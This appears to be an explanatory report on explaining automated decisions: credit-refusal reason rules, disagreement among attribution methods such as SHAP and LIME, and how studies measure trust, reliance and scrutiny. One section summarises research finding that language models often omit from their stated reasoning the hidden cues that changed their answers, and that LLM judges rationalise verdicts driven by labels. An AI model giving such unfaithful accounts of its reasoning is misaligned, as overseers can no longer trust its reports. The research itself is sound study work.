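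These rules come from a time when lenders used scorecards that awarded points for each factor. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a model so complex that it can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on them has to be able to check their accuracy. A second circular in 2023 warned lenders against simply choosing the closest match on the agency's sample form. If a lender lowered someone's credit limit because of her spending habits, for example, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

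This comes close to Rudin's stronger rule, though on different grounds. Lenders may use black boxes, but only those whose reasons they can state accurately. The CFPB may not press this point hard now. Circulars are only the agency's reading of the law, and in May 2025 its new leadership withdrew 67 guidance documents. But the act and the regulation both require lenders to give specific principal reasons, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. Applicants can also sue under the act themselves.

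### The letter for the refused loan

The refused applicant has a low income and a recent missed payment, and the lender's formula gives her 0.35. The lender would break the rule if it told her only "your score was too low", but would probably comply if it gave "insufficient income" and "recent missed payment" as the reasons, since these are the only two inputs and both lowered her score. If the record of the missed payment came from a credit reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name that agency and tell her that she can get a free copy of her report and dispute errors in it.

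With more inputs, the lender has to decide which reasons are the principal ones. The commentary accepts various methods and describes two, which compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed or with the average among all applicants. The loan formula has a joint penalty that belongs to neither factor alone. If the lender splits it equally, as the Shapley value does, the refused applicant loses 0.275 for low income and 0.175 for the missed payment.

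The people who passed with the lowest score, 0.60, have a low income but no missed payment. They lose 0.20 for income and nothing for payments. The applicant loses 0.075 more than they do for income and 0.175 more for payments, so the missed payment is the main reason the applicant did not pass.

Now suppose that out of every 100 applicants, 60 have neither problem, 20 have only a low income, 15 have only a missed payment and 5 have both. The average loss is

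income: (20 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.275) / 100 ≈ 0.054

missed payment: (15 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.175) / 100 ≈ 0.024

Compared with this average, the applicant is about 0.221 worse on income and 0.151 worse on payments. Low income is now the main reason, although neither she nor the model has changed. With two inputs this affects only the order, because both reasons would appear on the letter. If the model had forty inputs and the lender listed four, whether a reason appeared could depend on the method. The applicant would not know that another permitted method would have given a different list.

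The American rule therefore calls for something like a feature attribution, whereas the CJEU suggested a counterfactual. The applicant would not learn from the American letter that fixing either problem would have been enough. A letter saying only "you would have passed without the missed payment" would give her something she could act on, but it would probably break the American rule by omitting her income, which was also a principal reason. A lender with customers in both places would do best to state both reasons and add what would have changed the result.

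### Newer rules for other decisions

Some American states have tried to extend the duty to give reasons beyond credit. Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 that covered important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and loans. If a system contributed to an unfavourable decision, its deployer would have had to disclose the principal reasons, how and how much the system contributed, what type of data it used and where the data came from. The deployer would also have had to let the person correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Knowing the source of the data would be especially useful to someone whose record wrongly shows a missed payment. But the act met strong opposition, and in 2025 legislators moved its start from February to the end of June 2026 to gain time for changes. The 2024 wording therefore shows what its drafters wanted, but is a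 less reliable guide to what a Colorado lender must do at the end of 2026.

California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making in 2025. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people before using it and, on request, explain its purpose, its logic and the outcome for the person asking, though they may withhold trade secrets. As in the GDPR, the duty depends on how much humans are involved, and covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules mention lending, but the refused applicant might get little from them, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information covered by a federal financial privacy law, including much of what banks collect from applicants.

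The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A worker can ask the platform to explain any decision that an automated system took or supported, so the platform can't avoid the duty by involving a manager. If the platform suspends or closes her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can also ask for a human review and must get an answer within two weeks, while the refused loan applicant has no comparable deadline for a review.

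South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers what it calls high-impact AI, including systems that screen loan applications. Companies must have a plan for explaining the system's result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of the training data, but only so far as this is technically feasible. A Korean lender whose model nobody can understand could invoke that limit, whereas the CJEU has ruled that the complexity of their systems doesn't release European companies from the duty to explain.

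## Explanations that do not match the model

The CJEU expects a lender to explain the procedure it actually applied, and in the United States the CFPB's commentary on credit refusals, *Interp 9*, requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A refused applicant can't tell from the letter alone whether it meets this standard, because a false reason may sound more convincing than a true one.

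The faithfulness of an explanation is how closely it matches what the model did, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. Suppose the lender writes that the refused applicant's debts are too high for her income. Most people would accept that reason, but the lender's formula contains nothing about debts, so the explanation is plausible and unfaithful. Now suppose the lender writes that the missed payment lowered her score by 0.25 and would have lowered it by only 0.10 if she had earned more. She might think this is a mistake, but it follows exactly from the formula. Asking people whether an explanation convinces them therefore measures only its plausibility. Measuring its faithfulness requires comparing it with the model.

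### The main reason changes with the comparison

The letter about debts is not faithful to the model, but the lender still has more than one faithful letter to choose from. Her Shapley values gave low income the larger share of the drop in score when the baseline applicant had neither problem. If the baseline applicant instead has a low income but has paid on time, then L = 1, M = 0 and the baseline score is 0.60. Both people have a low income, so switching that input changes nothing, whichever input is switched first, and the missed payment accounts for the whole drop of 0.25.

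| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Share of low income | Share of missed payment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.80 | −0.275 | −0.175 | Low income |
| Low income only | 0.60 | 0 | −0.25 | Missed payment |
| Missed payment only | 0.70 | −0.35 | 0 | Low income |

Every row is correct, and the model and the refusal are the same in all three.

In practice a lender would compare her with a group of people and average the shares. Let q be the fraction of the group with a low income and no missed payment, and suppose the rest have neither problem. Then

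share of low income = −0.275(1 − q)

share of the missed payment = −0.175(1 − q) − 0.25q = −0.175 − 0.075q

and the two are equal when q = 2/7, or about 29%. If 25 of every 100 people in the group have a low income, the main reason for the refusal is her income. If 35 do, it is the missed payment.

The lender could defend either comparison group. The American commentary allows a comparison with people who barely passed, and in this model those are the people with a low income and no missed payment. A lender that did not want to disclose that it marks down poorer people could choose that group, and low income would not appear in the explanation.

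Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of comparison group matters in a more realistic model. They trained a gradient-boosting model on simulated credit records and set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20%. They then compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people who had just passed, chosen either at random or because the model's trees treated them as most similar to the applicant. They repeated the whole exercise five times. Switching between the two comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Keeping the comparison group but replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only 7%.

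One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. Compared with the random group, the overdue account contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 on the model's log-odds scale, and revolving credit, such as card debt, contributed slightly less than zero. The overdue account's contribution exceeded the gap because other parts of the record counted in the applicant's favour. Everybody in the similar group had also been late with a payment, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with this group, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and the overdue account 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the switch was unusually large. A real lender's data might also give a figure well above or below 32%. But an applicant who got a letter based on the random group would have reason to wait for the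 late payment to recede into the past, while one based on the similar group would give the applicant reason to pay down the cards, which could start at once.

### Who picks the reason

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a situation cooperative if everyone involved wants the most informative explanation, as engineers do when debugging a model. A loan refusal is adversarial, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the lender that wrote it.

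They argue that a complicated model's output generally has no single true reason, and that even an expert who could examine the whole model would not find one. A lender can therefore influence the explanation without saying anything false, through its choice of method, the method's settings, the reference group and the exact shape of the model. In one example, they applied four attribution methods to a boosted-tree model's output for one person. One method put a lot of weight on the first of the twelve inputs, while another put the most on the ninth.

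Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods can't achieve the law's aims in adversarial settings. They argue that lawmakers who want to leave lenders no discretion would have to forbid black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. That would help less with this problem than one might expect, because the loan formula is completely transparent and the main reason for its result still changes with the baseline. Publishing the formula does let the applicant, or an adviser, work out the other rows of the table and notice that the lender picked the row that suited it.

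A regulator could also reduce the discretion without changing the model, by requiring each lender to use one comparison group and one method for all its applicants. The lender would have to name the group in the letter, for example "compared with people who only just passed, your missed payment counted most". It would still choose a group that made it look good overall, but it couldn't change the group to suit a particular applicant.

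### Attribution methods that disagree

Data scientists had run into this problem before anybody measured it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution tools such as SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many slightly altered copies of a case. Of those interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations for the same loan decision, with a bankruptcy counting towards refusal in one and against it in the other.

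Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on such complaints. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top inputs that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only inputs that also have the same position in both lists. If one method ranks income, missed payments and debt in that order, and another ranks missed payments, income and debt, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3.

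One study applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants, so inputs that one method ranked high, the other tended to rank low. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with twenty inputs. On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On pictures, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of about zero.

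They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Later work has found more ways to change the reasons without changing the decisions. On credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but ranked them differently. LIME's top input, owning a home, was eleventh under SHAP. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets and found that tree-based and linear models get systematically different attributions even when their predictions are identical. So a lender's choice of model type, which applicants never see, can affect the reasons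 they receive.

Even the way a lender records data can change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined the effect of sorting a numerical input, such as age, into bands. The predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of cases, but a large majority of cases got a materially different SHAP attribution. SHAP and LIME use random samples, so their results vary slightly from run to run. The change in the attribution for age was larger than this variation in all six conditions for SHAP, but in only two for LIME. The overall ranking of the inputs hardly changed, though, so a letter that gave only the order of the reasons might often have stayed the same.

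Much of this disagreement may be less alarming than it looks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many comparisons are between methods that calculate different quantities, so their results shouldn't be expected to match. The refused applicant's slopes and her Shapley shares differ for this reason, and all of them are right. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise attributes some misreadings to the choice of baseline. This is a good defence of the methods, but it doesn't help an applicant much if she receives one number and no description of what it measures.

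### Testing an explanation by changing the inputs

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, but two methods can agree on a wrong answer. The direct test is to compare an explanation with the true importance of each input, which is possible for the loan formula and for simulated data. But as Krishna and colleagues point out, the true importances are usually unknown in the cases where people need post-hoc methods.

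Researchers test an explanation by changing the inputs and observing the output. If an explanation ranks income first, removing income should change the score more than removing anything else. For the refused applicant, replacing the low income with a good one raises the score from 0.35 to 0.70, while removing the missed payment raises it only to 0.60. The test seems to confirm that income is the main reason.

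But the tester had to replace the low income with something. Suppose she uses the most common value among applicants, and most of them have a low income. Then "removing" income changes nothing, and the missed payment comes out as more important. The result therefore depends on the choice of baseline, which the test was supposed to settle.

Changing inputs one at a time can also produce impossible records. Credit records often contain a card's balance, its limit and the percentage of the limit in use. Raising the balance alone makes these figures contradict each other, and the model's score for such a record is little help in understanding how it scores real applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by replacing all three together, but then the test can't show which of them mattered.

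Remove and Retrain takes out the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and trains the model again without them. If the explanation was right, the new model should be noticeably worse. Krishna and colleagues note that testers often can't do this because they have no access to the model. The test can also mislead when inputs duplicate each other. If the lender records each missed payment twice, once from its own files and once from a credit bureau, a model retrained without one record can use the other and lose no accuracy, so the missing record would seem not to matter. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

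*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a mathematical result that no attribution method can satisfy all of a short list of intuitive requirements, one of which is a form of faithfulness. A method is therefore unlikely to get a perfect score on any set of tests.

Bordt and colleagues go further and doubt that explanations are worth testing. At best, they argue, an examiner can check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. In more typical cases the explanation becomes redundant, and the examiner would do better to test the decisions directly. This seems right for a regulator who wants to know whether a lender treats women fairly. It is less convincing for a refused applicant whose letter contains one counterfactual claim, because staff can check that claim by re-scoring her file.

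### Language models that explain themselves

When someone asks a chatbot about a rash, the model usually writes the explanation itself. Many recent language models also write a long passage of reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Because the trace comes first, it is natural to read it as a record of the steps that led to the answer.

Researchers test this by planting a hint. They ask a model a question and note its answer. Then they ask the same question again with an added cue that points to a different answer, for example a remark that somebody else chose option B. If the model now answers B, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers look for it in the stated reasoning. The measure is

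share that mention the hint = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all answers that switched to the hinted one)

If 50 answers switch to the hinted option and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of them, the share that mention it is 20%. But language models can answer the same question differently each time, so some answers would have switched without the hint. If 5 of the 50 would have switched anyway, the share should be out of 45.

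The same thing could happen with the rash. Suppose the woman adds that a friend thinks it is ringworm, and the chatbot's answer changes from eczema to ringworm. If the reasoning describes only the rash's round shape and raised edge, it may all be true, but it leaves out the remark that changed the answer.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) summarises the history of these tests. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that models often relied on hidden cues and left them out of their stated reasoning. In 2025, Chen and co-authors at Anthropic extended the work to models that reason at length before answering, and found that they seldom mentioned the cues even when these had clearly influenced their answers.

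Checking whether a model mentions the hint is a fairly narrow test, because the rest of its reasoning could still be irrelevant to the answer. Other researchers therefore examine the reasoning itself, for example by making the model answer partway through. If the model nearly always gives the answer it would have given at the end, the remaining steps had little effect on it.

### Language models as judges

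Tapwal and colleagues applied the same idea to language models that grade other texts, which developers use because human graders are slow and expensive. They were concerned about rationalisation, meaning explanations that persuade people but cite things that didn't cause the verdict. They had five models choose the better of two summaries and explain the choice in a few sentences. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases from the same language model, so neither was really better. The researchers changed only the labels, for example by marking one summary as written by a language model and the other by older software, swapping those labels, or attaching an official-looking badge that meant nothing.

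When the judges saw swapped labels and then the correct ones, they changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. The explanations changed even where the verdict didn't. The average distance between an explanation written with labels and one written without them was 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. These figures may be too high, since the same measure gave 0.08 to 0.28 in the study's other experiments.

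Two different explanations of the same verdict can both be true, as the loan model shows, so a changed explanation does not by itself prove unfaithfulness. Better evidence is that the wording sometimes followed the label. This happened in about 43% of one model's explanations and 25% to 35% of another's, but in at most 10% for the other three.

Asking for more careful reasons did not reliably help. In one experiment the researchers padded a summary with redundant sentences. Judges that gave only a verdict and a short explanation echoed the cue in 30% to 55% of their explanations, for example by praising the padding as detail. When the prompt told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first, the figure rose to between 48% and 70%. A stricter procedure worked much better. The judges had to write notes with quotations from the texts, could not change the notes afterwards,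 and had to derive their scores from the notes alone. They then echoed the cue in 15% to 26% of explanations and changed their verdicts after the labels were corrected in 5% to 22% of cases, though they also declared more ties.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubted that explanation methods could discipline a model the way having to write reasons disciplines a judge. The locked notes seem to be an exception, since the model must commit to the evidence before it decides. But the experiment covered only summaries and reported no margins of error, and its five models, with roughly seven to nine billion weights each, are far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

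Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that commercial chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the reasoning trace instead of the full trace. The woman with the rash would then be reading a summary of a trace that may itself be incomplete, and the cue that changed her answer could be missing from either. Palod and colleagues also found that readers who saw full traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong.

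### Using an imperfect explanation

Defenders of these methods reply that an explanation can be useful without being complete. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of testing a model. *XALIGN* (2026) suggests how that could work for credit data. It displays the results of several methods together and recommends trusting the patterns on which they agree, such as the effects of the loan's length and amount. Where they disagree, as they partly did about age, it recommends presenting the result as uncertain. Sullivan's defence of idealisations also supports the defenders' reply, since a simplified account can be right about what a person needs to know.

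This reply is stronger for developers and loan officers than for applicants. A developer who sees three methods disagree about age can investigate further, but an applicant learns very little from being told that the methods disagree about her.

A language model's stated reasoning is more useful for what it mentions than for what it leaves out. Suppose a lender uses a model to summarise applications, and the model's reasoning mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. The loan officer then has a good reason to investigate, and can run the summary again without the address to see whether it changes. If the reasoning doesn't mention the neighbourhood, the officer learns much less, because models in the hint tests often left out the hint that had changed their answers.

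The lender can also tell the refused applicant that either a higher income or a clean payment record alone would have been enough for approval. This is true whichever row of the table the lender prefers.

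## Trust, reliance and scrutiny, and how to measure them

An explanation can be true and still leave a loan officer no better at spotting a wrong score. To find out whether explanations make people more critical, researchers have to distinguish trust, reliance and scrutiny. Researchers still use the definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004): the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of following a model's output. Scrutiny means checking outputs and telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

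In Lee and See's account, people's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, trust shapes what they intend to do, and they act on the intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. So trust, in their words, "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

### How each can change without the others

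Suppose a loan officer thinks the lender's model is excellent, but the bank's rules make him compare the income on every file with the applicant's payslips. He trusts the system and still checks it. A colleague thinks the model is poor, but she has forty files to finish by five o'clock and must write a memo whenever she overrules a score, so she follows nearly all the scores. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reports that earlier reviews found that time pressure and heavy workloads increase people's reliance on automated advice, and that undue trust becomes more likely as the advice gets harder to verify.

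People can also rely on scores equally but scrutinize them differently. Two officers might each follow 95 of 100 scores, one after reading every file and the other without opening any. Only the first could have noticed that a recorded missed payment never happened.

Scrutiny is harder to observe than trust or reliance. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied records of real chatbot conversations and counted a reply as scrutiny if the user asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer. They stress that this measures a visible act and doesn't establish that the user was right. It also misses checking that users don't mention. A woman who looks up her rash in a medical reference, finds that the chatbot was correct and moves on to her next question would be counted as having accepted the answer without scrutiny.

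### What people report about their trust

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the research. The survey notes that some people find it hard to reflect on their attitude to a system, and that results from different questions are hard to compare. If officers in one study report more trust than officers in another, the cause may be the explanations or the wording of the questions. Even established questionnaires may not measure the same thing. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that two trust scales measured different things.

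A bigger problem is that the trust people report poorly predicts what they do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators work on several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for each task. Aviators who were generally more trusting of technology also reported more trust in this system, but neither measure predicted how much they used it. They followed its prompts more often when their workload was higher. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, but a review by Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found that the average correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it was quite low.

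Trust ratings can still be useful despite these findings. A low correlation between trust ratings and reliance across people could hide a stronger link within each person, because two officers who trust a system equally may rate their trust 3 and 4 out of 5. Sometimes the attitude itself matters, for example when a lender wants to know whether its staff will object to a new system. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) recommends using questionnaires to capture people's perception of their trust and also measuring reliance, which demonstrates it. But if explanations raise officers' average trust rating from 3 to 4, that doesn't show whether the officers now catch more mistakes, fewer, or the same number.

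### Following the right outputs

Overreliance is following an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Lee and See give an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't step in when its automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for a day before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

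Several common measures of reliance come out the same whether the model was right or wrong. The agreement fraction is the share of a person's decisions that match the model's output. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is how far the person moves towards the model's figure, as a share of the initial gap. If a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, the model gives 35% and the officer settles on 50%, he has moved 10 of the 25 points, so the weight is 0.4.

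Overall accuracy reflects who was right, but it can also mislead. In a hypothetical experiment, loan officers review 100 old loan files. The lender granted all of these loans, so the researchers know who repaid. A model predicts "repays" or "defaults" for each file and is right in 80 of them. Officers accept or reject each prediction, and since there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one gives the right one. One group sees only the predictions, and another also sees explanations. The table gives invented averages for both groups and, for comparison, the results that other ways of deciding would achieve.

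| Who decides | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Errors caught | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without explanations | 60 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Officers with explanations | 72 | 16 | 4 | 76 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Someone who tosses a coin | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| A skilled critic | 72 | 4 | 16 | 88 |

The explanations raise the officers' accuracy from 70 to 76 but reduce the number of model mistakes they catch from 10 to 4. A study that reported only accuracy would count the explanations as a success. Accuracy rises because the officers less often overrule a model that is usually right. It would rise further if they accepted every output, but then their review would serve no purpose.

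Whether accuracy rises also depends on how good the model is. If it were right in only 50 of the 100 files and the officers accepted the same proportions of its right and wrong answers as before, explanations would lower the number of correct decisions from 62.5 to 55. Explanations would leave accuracy unchanged if the model were right two-thirds of the time. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice* that, in general, if a system is more accurate than the people it advises, accepting more of its advice improves their results, even if they are bad at telling good advice from bad.

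Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. With explanations, the officers reject 8 right outputs instead of 20, but they follow 16 wrong ones instead of 10. If following a wrong output does more than twice as much damage as rejecting a right one, the explanations do more harm than good.

### More critical or only more sceptical

Being more sceptical means accepting fewer outputs, right or wrong, while being more critical means getting better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones. The coin-tosser in the table is very sceptical but not at all critical. They catch as many errors as the officers without explanations, but only by rejecting half of all outputs.

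Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures these separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who have to spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. In its simplest version, each output leaves the officer more or less confident that it is right. His confidence varies from case to case along one bell curve for right outputs and another, centred lower, for wrong ones, and the two curves have the same spread. He accepts any output for which his confidence is above some cut-off. Let H be the share of right outputs he accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Then

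sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.90) ≈ 1.28. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, and it is 0 for someone who can't tell right from wrong outputs at all. The response bias is negative for people who lean towards accepting and positive for people who lean towards rejecting. For the two groups of officers,

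without explanations: H = 60/80 = 0.75 and F = 10/20 = 0.50, so d′ ≈ 0.67 and c ≈ −0.34

with explanations: H = 72/80 = 0.90 and F = 16/20 = 0.80, so d′ ≈ 0.44 and c ≈ −1.06

The officers with explanations are worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones and much more willing to accept both. The skilled critic has a sensitivity of about 2.1.

The fall in sensitivity depends partly on the assumption about bell curves. Without explanations, the officers rejected 30 outputs, 10 of them wrong. With explanations, they rejected 12, 4 of them wrong. In both groups, a third of the rejections were justified. The second group's results are what we would expect if the first group had accepted a random 18 of the 30 outputs it rejected. Under another theory, therefore, the officers' ability could have stayed the same while only their willingness to accept outputs grew. Under either theory, the explanations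 did not make them more critical.

Changing the cut-off can't make up for poor sensitivity. With a d′ of 0.67 and a model that is right 80% of the time, the best possible cut-off gives about 80.2 correct decisions in 100, with the officer accepting more than 98 of the outputs. To be a useful check on this model, he has to become better at recognising its mistakes.

### What a study has to report

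A study of explanations should therefore report how often people accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. The second figure alone isn't enough, because people could lower it by rejecting everything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies chosen because they measured appropriate reliance. Of these, 13 reported overreliance but only 8 reported underreliance, while 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Some of the others used relative measures, which serve a similar purpose.

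Researchers also have to decide how many wrong outputs to include. The officers in the invented experiment see only 20, so a few lucky guesses could noticeably change F. Shares of 0 and 1 are also a problem, because z is infinite for them. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does in a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates. In the loan experiment, someone who accepts everything would then have H = 80.5/81 and F = 20.5/21, which gives a d′ of about 0.52. That is higher than the 0.44 of the officers with explanations, although this person does not distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones.

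The error disappears if a study includes as many wrong outputs as right ones. Palod and colleagues did this by giving each participant four right and four wrong answers from a language model. But systems in real use are seldom wrong half the time, and people who keep seeing mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Accuracy in such a study therefore poorly predicts accuracy in practice.

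To measure the effect of an explanation, a study needs a comparison group that sees the output without one. If officers with explained scores do better than officers with no model at all, the scores alone might be responsible. Palod and colleagues included a group that saw only the question and the model's answer.

Finally, a study should measure how well people do without help. One way is to have each person decide first, then see the output, then decide again, as in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Suppose the officers in the invented experiment would decide 62 of the 100 files correctly by themselves, and never change a decision that matches the model's output. Their own decisions match 50 of the model's right outputs and 8 of its wrong ones. That leaves 30 files in which the model is right and they are wrong, and 12 in which they are right and the model is wrong.

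| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that the model corrects | 10 of 30 (33%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Right decisions that they keep against the model | 10 of 12 (83%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

Researchers call the first row relative AI reliance and the second relative self-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that both leave out cases of initial agreement because these don't clearly show whether someone relied on the system. Of the 60 right outputs that officers without explanations accepted, 50 matched decisions they would have made anyway. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted correct advice they had disagreed with in 34% of cases and kept a correct answer against wrong advice in 80%. The figures for officers without explanations are close to these.

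Deciding before seeing the model's output may change people's behaviour, since someone who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. An officer who opens a file and sees 0.35 at the top has made no such commitment. Comparing against a separate group that never sees the output avoids this problem, but can't show which individual decisions the model changed.

The meaning of the main result also depends on how well the officers do without the model. If they decide 62 files correctly by themselves, scores of 70 without explanations and 76 with them mean that the model helps in both cases. If they could decide 78 correctly by themselves, the same scores would mean that the model made them worse and that the explanations recovered only part of the loss.

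## Experiments with feature explanations and transparent models

In the invented experiment, explanations made loan officers more willing to accept scores but no better at spotting the wrong ones. Researchers have run many real experiments of this kind since about 2018. Most give people feature attributions, and a few show them the model itself.

### Showing people the whole model

In 2018 many researchers assumed that people would use a model better if they could read it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side using a linear model. The model had either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Both versions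 gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, a fifth of whom had no model. After ten practice apartments, they went through twelve new ones. For each, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments oddly had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them considerably too high.

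People who saw the weights of the two-input model, which was simulatable in Lipton's sense, were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model's estimates were better than theirs. On the two odd apartments, people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistakes less than people who couldn't.

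Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, and their later experiments support this. When participants had to estimate the price before they saw the model, those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the gap between people who saw the weights and people who didn't almost disappeared. So people were probably too busy reading the model to notice the apartment, rather than persuaded by the weights that a bathroom without a bedroom is worth the money. Similarly, an officer working out how the joint penalty affects the refused applicant may miss the line in her file about parental leave.

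The experiment is good evidence that a transparent model can distract people, but it doesn't refute Rudin's case for transparency. The participants were online workers who earned $2.50 and were new to the model, and they were tested on one kind of mistake. None of them was an analyst who could use the weights to correct the data, as Rudin recommends. A loan officer who uses the same short formula every day might also stop needing to read it. Still, the experiment gives lenders reason to doubt that printing the formula next to the score will help their officers catch more errors from the first day.

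### When explanations win agreement

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies reporting gains from explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help, so people could have raised their scores just by agreeing with it more often. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering questions from the American law school admission test.

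All the AI-assisted groups saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation of that answer, and others saw explanations of the AI's top two answers so that they could compare the arguments. Another group saw one explanation when the AI was confident and two when it wasn't. Some of the explanations came from the AI and others from human experts.

People and the AI together did better than either alone (complementary performance). But explanations didn't add to the gain people already got from seeing the AI's answer and its confidence. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Explanations written by human experts didn't add to the gain either, so the result can't be blamed solely on the method used to generate the machine explanations.

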